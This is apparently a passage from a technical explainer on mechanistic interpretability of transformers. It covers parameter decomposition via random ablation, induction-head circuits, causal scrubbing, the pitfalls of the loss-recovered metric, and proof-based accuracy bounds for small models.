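The number that expresses this necessity is a part's causal importance, $g_c$. It is 1 if the model needs the part at a given position and 0 if the part can go without changing the output. Testing every combination of parts would take far too long, so a second network learns to predict the importances by random ablation:

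1. The second network assigns each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for the current text and position.
2. The method draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each part and keeps the fraction $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$ of it.
3. The model runs with $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^T$ in place of $W$, and the method measures how far the predictions move.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the second network to reduce this change and the total importance, while keeping the sum of all parts close to $W$.

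Random ablation keeps a part with importance 1 in full and scales a part with importance 0 by a random fraction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method that only removed parts together could call two parts unimportant because their effects cancel. The randomness guards against this. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but if random ablation keeps 0.9 of the first and 0.2 of the second, the logit changes by 1.4. Both parts then count as important, which is correct if the aim is to describe what the model computes.

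### A toy induction model taken apart

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tried the method on an attention-only model whose mechanism they could predict. The model had two layers with one head each, a 16-dimensional residual stream, and no normalisation or MLP layers. Each text had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A marker token appeared once at a random place and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed the first marker.

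The expected mechanism is the usual induction circuit, where the marker is the repeated token and the answer token is the one that followed the marker's first appearance.

The second network that predicts importance needed a change, because the same token can matter in one place and not in another. Christensen and Smith gave it a small attention layer of its own so that it could take the context into account. They allowed 100 parts per matrix, and the method used very few:

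| Matrix | Parts used | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, queries | 1 | Answer token |
| First layer, keys | 1 | First marker, and about 18% of other tokens |
| First layer, values | 1 | First marker |
| Second layer, queries | 1 | Final marker |
| Second layer, keys | 1 | Answer token |
| Second layer, values | 11, about 5 at a time | Answer token |

The positions are the ones the mechanism requires. The exception in the last row also makes sense, because the second head has to pass on which of 128 tokens it found, and one direction can't separate that many clearly. Removing the position information from the answer token's query reduced that token's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09, which supports the role of position in the first layer.

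One part per matrix is enough for the matching because the task has only one marker. The first head only needs to pass on whether the previous token was the marker. An induction head in a language model has to match thousands of different tokens, so its queries and keys would need many more parts.

The sum of all the parts was almost identical to the original weights. Keeping only the important parts barely changed the final predictions, but it did change the attention patterns in the first layer. Their average KL divergence from the originals was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be because training counted only the prediction at the last token, so most first-layer attention had no effect on the result. The decomposition therefore captures the behaviour that matters for the task but doesn't describe the rest of what the head does. It also needed fewer parts than an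 SVD pruned by removing the smallest singular values one by one.

When a decomposition has only a little text to explain, a close match to the model's output can be misleading. Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, using only two sentences about athletes. They warn that with so little text, the parts can learn a new shortcut to the right answer instead of the method the model uses. To make this harder, they replaced only some of the layers at a time.

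### Parts that span several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers, six heads per layer, MLP layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the matrices of all heads in a layer together, so a single part can read one direction from the residual stream and write to the queries of several heads. Most attention parts spanned several heads. In their examples, parts spread over heads produced previous-token behaviour, and one pair of query and key parts detected "it" together with a verb such as "is".

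The whole decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which 205 were active at a typical position. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats, which rose to 2.84 under random ablation and to 2.94 when only the parts of nonzero importance were kept. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts miss a good deal of what it learned.

Random ablation may miss the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for it. They repeatedly adjusted the fractions of the supposedly unimportant parts to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160, so the parts are unimportant only under fairly mild tests. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. They also saw signs that some parts still had two unrelated functions, depending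 on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or against it.

This kind of training takes a lot of compute, because every step runs the whole model under several ablations, and the gradient for an early matrix must pass back through all the later layers.

### Tying parts to features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) avoid most of that computation by training each matrix on its own output. They also link each part to one residual-stream feature, of the kind a sparse autoencoder learns, and the part is active only where that feature is active. They don't use random ablation or require the parts to add up to the original matrix. Decomposing GPT-2 small still took 2 billion tokens and produced 442,368 parts across 72 matrices.

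They used these parts to study heads on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 4.11, a previous-token head, attends from "went" to "John". Some of the query and key parts that contribute to this attention were active on nearly every token of the sentence. Others were specific, with queries that responded to words following a name and keys that responded to names. Deleting the specific parts from the weights reduced attention from "went" to "John" more than deleting the general ones did. So even a head that attends one token back almost everywhere may do so partly because of which words are there. The output parts of head 4.11 then marked "went" as following a name, and in one case as following a name like "John".

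Head 5.5 is an induction head. At the second "John" it attends to "went", and the strongest pair of parts matched a name in the query with "follows a name" in the key. Deleting this pair removed the induction pattern. This roughly agrees with the known mechanism, but the pair can't explain why the head attends more to "went" than to "and", which also follows a name ("Mary"). Cao and colleagues found no part for "follows John" and suggest that a decomposition with more parts might contain one. The deletion results come from a single sentence.

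A broader editing test covered one matrix in each of three models, all with MLP layers. Only one was an attention matrix, the output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The test went as follows:

1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and choose a target feature.
2. Find the parts with the largest estimated effect on that feature and subtract them from the weights.
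3. Measure what share of the total change in all features falls on the target.
4. Divide by the share for an equal number of randomly chosen parts.

For single targets in Qwen-3-8B, the share of the change that affected the target feature was 6.7 times as large for these edits as for random ones. For edits based on the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance, although that method was designed and tested on a much smaller model. All these edits were imprecise. Even when the ratio was 6.7, only 5.3% of the change affected the target feature, and the rest affected other features. A simpler variant, which uses one direction both to decide when a part is active and to read its input, reached 5.0%. Its ratio was only 2.5 because its random edits happened to affect the target feature more.

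## Testing a proposed algorithm against the model's behaviour

To test an explanation, researchers first have to write it as an algorithm that makes a definite prediction for every text. "This head continues repeated sequences" is too vague, because it leaves open what happens if the current token has occurred several times before, or never. For a two-layer model, a version that runs might be:

1. Find every earlier position where the token before it is the same as the current token.
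2. Divide the induction head's attention equally among those positions. If there are none, put it all on the start token.
3. Add 5 times the attention on each of those tokens to that token's logit. The start token adds nothing.
4. Add the direct path's column for the current token and apply the softmax.

Researchers can then test the algorithm by comparing its predictions with the model's, replacing one part of the model with it, or randomising everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct.

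### Comparing predictions

In the earlier example, where "Harry" follows "Harry Potter", the model gives "Potter", "Harry" and "said" probabilities of 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06. Its induction head puts 96% of its attention on "Potter". The algorithm above puts all of the head's attention there and gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.05. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.001 nats, so the algorithm describes the model very well on this text.

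A simpler measure is agreement, the share of texts on which the model and the algorithm rank the same token first. It doesn't measure how much probability each gives that token. An algorithm that gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would still agree with the model, although the KL divergence would be 0.65 nats. Conversely, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the algorithm gives them 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree about the top token, but the divergence is less than 0.001 nats.

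It helps to decide beforehand how small the difference has to be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set a limit of 0.0001 nats for a two-layer model with MLP layers that checks nested brackets. The divergence was 1.74 times that limit. This is still very close agreement, but because the limit was fixed in advance, the result couldn't be presented as a success.

McCann also warns about tests that can't fail. Passing such a test shows only that the software works. One compared the model's weights with those of a reference version that McCann had built from the same weights, so the difference had to be zero. Another compared the predicted and measured effects of ablation, but the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement.

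### Loss recovered

Most explanations cover only part of a model, such as one head, so they don't predict tokens by themselves. Researchers then substitute the algorithm for that part and run the rest of the model as usual. The standard score is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} .$$

The baseline is the loss after ablating the part of the model that the algorithm is supposed to explain. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats for the full model, 4.0 for the ablated model and 3.2 when the algorithm replaces that part. Ablation raises the loss by 1.0 nats, and the algorithm removes 0.8 nats of that increase, so the loss recovered is 80%.

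The score can exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A substitute that worked better than the original part, with a loss of 2.9, would score 110%, and one that did worse than ablation, with a loss of 4.1, would score −10%.

### Substituting an attention pattern

Scherlis ran this kind of test on his two-layer attention-only models. He replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head. He replaced only the scores, so the head's own OV circuit still determined the effect of attending to a token.

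For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the rest of the head's attention hardly affects the loss. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches of the form "A B ... A" recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, "A B C ... A B", recovered another 10%.

About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore depends on attention that neither rule describes. Some of it may come from matching similar tokens, since the OV circuit also copied tokens with similar meanings, but the test can't confirm this. It also can't show how the head finds its matches, because the idealised scores don't use the queries and keys.

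### Resampling what an explanation calls irrelevant

An explanation makes claims about what doesn't matter as well as what does. If the induction head's query depends only on the current token, then changing all the other inputs to the query should leave the predictions as they are. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a general procedure called causal scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it with an artificial model that receives three numbers. The explanation to be tested is:

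- Part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3.
- Part B computes whether the second number is greater than 3.
- Part D combines A and B and computes whether at least one of the numbers is greater than 3.
- The third number and part C are irrelevant.

If the explanation is right, A's output on the input (5, 6, 7) can be replaced by its output on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. D's output can be replaced too, but B's can't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's output can be replaced by its output on any input. Causal scrubbing starts at the model's output, works backwards, and makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, with inputs chosen at random. The explanation passes the test if the loss stays about the same.

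The replacements are outputs that the model produced on some other input, which makes them more natural than zeros or averages. But the combination of inputs from several texts may still be unusual.

Chan and colleagues stress that passing the test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. The exchanges depend only on which inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. An explanation in which A computes whether the first number is 3 or less would allow the same exchanges and get the same score.

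Interpreting a score requires knowing the number and kind of exchanges used to obtain it. The explanation "everything matters", for example, allows no exchanges, so it recovers 100% of the loss but explains nothing.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

The Redwood team applied the procedure to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Like the models of Elhage and colleagues, this model added positional information only to the queries and keys. The team used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first.

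The test texts were passages of up to 300 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The team kept only predictions that followed tokens after which a simple induction rule predicted better than bigram statistics. The sample still included cases where induction gave the wrong answer, because the team didn't filter predictions by whether induction was right.

For the baseline, the team ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and the rest of the model on the real one. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, and the explanation had to recover this difference of 0.053. The team paired each text with the same unrelated text in every experiment, which made the comparisons less noisy.

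The first hypothesis was the standard account of induction. In the example with "Harry Potter", it makes three claims:

- The value at "Potter" depends only on the embedding of "Potter".
- The query at the second "Harry" depends only on the embedding of "Harry".
- The key at "Potter" depends only on what the previous-token head brings from the position before it.

The team tested each claim by taking every other input to the values, queries or keys from the unrelated text. The model recovered 90% of the loss when they tested the claim about values, 79% for keys and only 51% for queries. When they tested all three claims together, it recovered 35%. Redwood had asked some of the people who worked on the 2022 induction-head paper to guess this last figure, and they were roughly right.

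The researchers then revised the hypothesis in steps:

1. They allowed for the other first-layer heads. Many of these attend partly to the current token and so add a predictable transformation of its embedding, which the induction heads may have learned to use. The new hypothesis included this effect but took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated text, so that details of those patterns couldn't help.
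2. They let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, because induction heads can match more than one token.
3. They ran the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads without any resampling. These three often attended to every copy of the current token, wherever it occurred.
4. They replaced the exemption for those three heads with a specific claim. In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same value vector, so attending to an earlier copy gives the same result as attending to the current one. The team wrote each head's output as what it would be with attention only to the current token, plus a remainder, and resampled the remainder. The previous-token head went back to its treatment in step 2.
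5. They described when the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern. It does so after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks, and at "to" and full stops. They then resampled its pattern only from positions of the same type, typical or atypical.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
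| 2. Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four heads exempt | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Copies treated as the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The third revision scored highest, at 91%, but it left four heads as they were. The fifth is the best explanation because it made definite claims about all four and still recovered 89%. Scores were lower on all tokens than on the selected ones.

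A low score can also be misleading, which is why the fourth revision was needed. When the team took a head's attention pattern from an unrelated text, the copies of the current token were in different places, so the head's output changed a lot. The head's behaviour was still simple, but the hypothesis had described where the head attends instead of what it outputs.

The 35% and Scherlis's 65% come from different tests and possibly different models. His test replaced the pattern itself, so the match was always perfect. In causal scrubbing, the head has to find the match with its own weights, but some of the inputs to those weights come from the wrong text. A head can therefore behave much like the simple rule but depend on many more inputs than the rule includes.

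### How a good score can mislead

Loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline. If the model's loss is 3.0 nats and the substituted model's is 3.2, a baseline of 3.4 gives a score of 50%. If the baseline is uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8, the same substitution scores 97%.

Redwood's other test case was a three-layer transformer with MLP layers that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model's loss was 0.0003. Shuffling the labels gave a baseline loss of 4.30, because the model was then confidently wrong on many strings. The team's most detailed hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, so it recovered 72% of the difference between the baseline loss and the model's loss.

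Only 26% of the strings were balanced. A model that ignored the string and always answered "26% balanced" would have a loss of

$$-0.26 \ln 0.26 - 0.74 \ln 0.74 \approx 0.57 ,$$

which is less than half of 1.22. On the team's scale, this constant guess recovers 87%. With the constant guess as the baseline instead, the detailed hypothesis would score about −113%. A simpler hypothesis that had recovered 93% would drop to a little under half.

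The team later acknowledged that it should have included this comparison, but argued that the result is still meaningful. The scrubbed model remains as confident as the original, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The team thought the model would probably do much better than a constant guess if one retrained a simple rescaling of its outputs, but hadn't tested this.

Errors on different tokens can also cancel in the average loss. Suppose the full model has losses of 1 and 5 on two tokens, and the substituted model has losses of 5 and 1. Both average 3, so the loss recovered is 100%, even though the substituted model predicts the first token much worse and the second much better. Measuring the KL divergence on each token would reveal the difference.

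In the parentheses model, one head checked every position for evidence of imbalance. The team claimed that the head's input at each position mattered only through the result of one test there. To check this, they replaced each input with one from a different string that had the same test result. This recovered 77%. The inputs evidently carried other evidence of imbalance too, and with up to 40 inputs, some of that evidence usually reached the head and made the model answer "unbalanced".

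The researchers then made the claim more specific by splitting each input into several terms and drawing the terms from different strings. The score rose to 84%, although a stricter claim should lower the score or leave it unchanged. It rose because mixing terms from different strings had diluted the stray evidence. The researchers considered the improvement unjustified and proposed letting an adversary choose the most damaging exchanges that a hypothesis allows. In this case, the adversary would draw all the terms from the same string again, which would bring the score back to 77%.

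Finally, the test texts may not distinguish the right explanation from a similar one. Under an early hypothesis, two of the heads checked for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and this recovered 88%. Nothing about this score suggested a mistake, but the heads also checked that the string began with an opening parenthesis. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. The two versions differ only on strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers but start with a closing parenthesis, and these were a small part of the sample.

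### Whether an explanation should depend on the data

Redwood's tests measure how well an explanation works on a chosen set of texts. In the discussion of his exclusive-or example, Shlegeris doubted that anyone could understand a model without reference to its inputs, because its internal workings are closely tied to facts about its data. He thought interpretability research should accept this dependence.

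Olah agreed that data is useful, just as watching a program run helps someone reverse engineer it. But he mainly wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied, and an explanation tied to one set of texts gives less assurance about that. He was more worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of texts than about general explanations that are incomplete.

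His concern came partly from experience. In Anthropic's early days, he had casually investigated how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He found clear patterns and a partial explanation, but the explanation failed when he returned to the full range of training text. The components he thought he had understood had other functions there, which were often their main ones. He might therefore prefer a toy model trained only on the narrow task, since the explanation could then cover everything the model had learned.

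A Redwood researcher replied that the account of induction heads has the same limitation. It describes what certain heads do on texts with repetition, but those heads also do an unknown amount of other work. Olah thought that most induction heads mainly perform induction. He also saw the scrubbing results as refining the description of that job, much as a supposed golden retriever detector might turn out to detect floppy ears. The Redwood researcher conceded that the results didn't bear on whether the heads have unrelated jobs.

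Another Redwood researcher largely accepted the point about toy models. He wasn't sure that researchers learn much more from studying a real model on a narrow task than from training a small model for that task. He thought narrow questions could be worth asking, such as why a model behaves strangely on some kind of input, but he expected the answers to refer to its behaviour on other texts as well.

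Olah also suggested connecting the two approaches by combining a general account of the mechanism with a particular set of texts to produce a simpler account for those texts. For attention-only models, the token tables provide the general account, and the tests in this section show how much of it is needed for a given set of texts.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

One can directly test what a model will do on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, MLP layers included, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training strings. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind.

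The researchers then used strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested wrongly. Some models accepted these strings and others rejected them. A third, smaller group judged them by the first symbol alone, which it didn't do on familiar strings. Accuracy on the familiar strings could not have distinguished these groups.

A model's attention patterns on familiar strings could help predict whether it would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. In some models, a head at the end of the string distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that point from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the rule. The team found a similar connection in 79 models that turn English statements into questions.

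To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the team ablated their attention patterns by making all heads attend equally to every available token. Models with the less common kind of nesting-related head then followed the rule less often, as expected if the heads carry it out. Models with the more common kind followed it more often, so their attention patterns had been working against the rule, even though those patterns predicted that a model would follow it.

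The effects of ablation also depended on the data. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings, but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar strings.

The study partly supports both sides of the exchange. By looking inside the model, the researchers could predict behaviour on data from other sources using only data from a familiar one. But a causal test on the familiar data didn't show what the model's parts would do on other data. The researchers also knew the two candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models in which to look for a pattern, advantages that are rare in practice.

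### Proving a minimum accuracy

Tests on samples don't show what happens on untested inputs. For a small enough model, an explanation of how it works can help prove that it is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Gross and colleagues did this for their 151 one-layer, one-head models that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

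There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can run the model on all of them. This proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations and would be infeasible with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary.

A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. As in the discussion of competing tokens, multiplying a logit difference by the softmax denominator turns it into a sum with one term per source token. Take the input 60, 7, 12, 30, and ignore order. The sum for this input is exactly the average of the sums for two simpler ones:

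$$S(60, 7, 12, 30) = \tfrac12\big[S(60, 7, 7, 30) + S(60, 12, 12, 30)\big] .$$

If 60 has the highest logit on both simpler inputs, it must also have the highest logit on the original. The proof therefore only needs to cover combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, of these combinations, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each.

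An even shorter proof avoids checking triples and uses more of the explanation. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, so a number five below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention. The proof can treat all such small numbers together and assume each has the worst possible effect on the logits.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
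| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without separating averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proven accuracies are averages over the 151 models, whose true accuracy hardly varies. A bound of 70.2% means the argument can't rule out errors on the other 29.8% of inputs, even though the models make almost none.

The last two rows differ by one trick. Suppose two quantities both depend on $y$. The first is 0 when $y = 1$ and 10 when $y = 2$, and the second is 10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of only 0, because the minimums occur at different values of $y$. If the second quantity also depends slightly on something else, one can add its average for each $y$ to the first quantity and bound only the small deviations from that average separately. Knowing which parts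 of the model barely vary shows where this works.

Such a proof is like an ablation in which every unexplained part takes the value that does the most damage. Causal scrubbing draws those values at random, so it measures typical damage and can't guarantee anything. The proof holds for every input, but it assumes coincidences that may never happen.

The bound also tests the explanation. Some of the shorter proofs approximate the QK table by a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the source number. In models where this approximation was more accurate, the same type of proof usually gave a tighter bound for the same amount of work.

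The main obstacle is how small errors add up. If 100 errors of 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically about 1, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated the separate matrices behind the QK table and assumed their errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They also found no way to handle the OV circuit that was much shorter than multiplying it out. The proofs gave them no new insight into how the models work.

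Researchers have since looked for better bounds and for ways to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues on models trained on group operations, such as addition on a clock face. They found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The 2026 paper also outlines how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features, and applies the idea to language models with MLP layers.

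The derivation bounds the error after each layer by the error before it, multiplied by the most that the layer can enlarge it, plus the new error that the layer adds. If each of four layers can triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 may grow to 0.81. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to be informative for the full model.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron then preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full set of features, compared with 10% without the penalty. This is progress towards shorter proofs, but no one can yet prove how accurate a whole language model is.

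### A checklist for judging an explanation

- Can someone run it? It should give a prediction for every text it claims to cover, including awkward cases such as several matches or none.
- What are the three losses behind the percentage? Ask for the baseline, the full model and the substituted model, and compare them with the best constant guess or with bigram statistics.
- Do the predictions match token by token? A low KL divergence on individual tokens rules out errors that cancel in the average.
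- How much did the test leave untouched? Heads or inputs that the researchers exempted are still unexplained.
- Could the test have failed? Look for a limit set in advance, and for comparisons that would come out well whatever the model did.
- Which texts did the researchers use, and how did they choose them? The set should include texts on which rival explanations make different predictions.
- Does the claim concern typical or worst cases? Random resampling supports only the first, and the second needs a proof or at least a search for the most damaging inputs.
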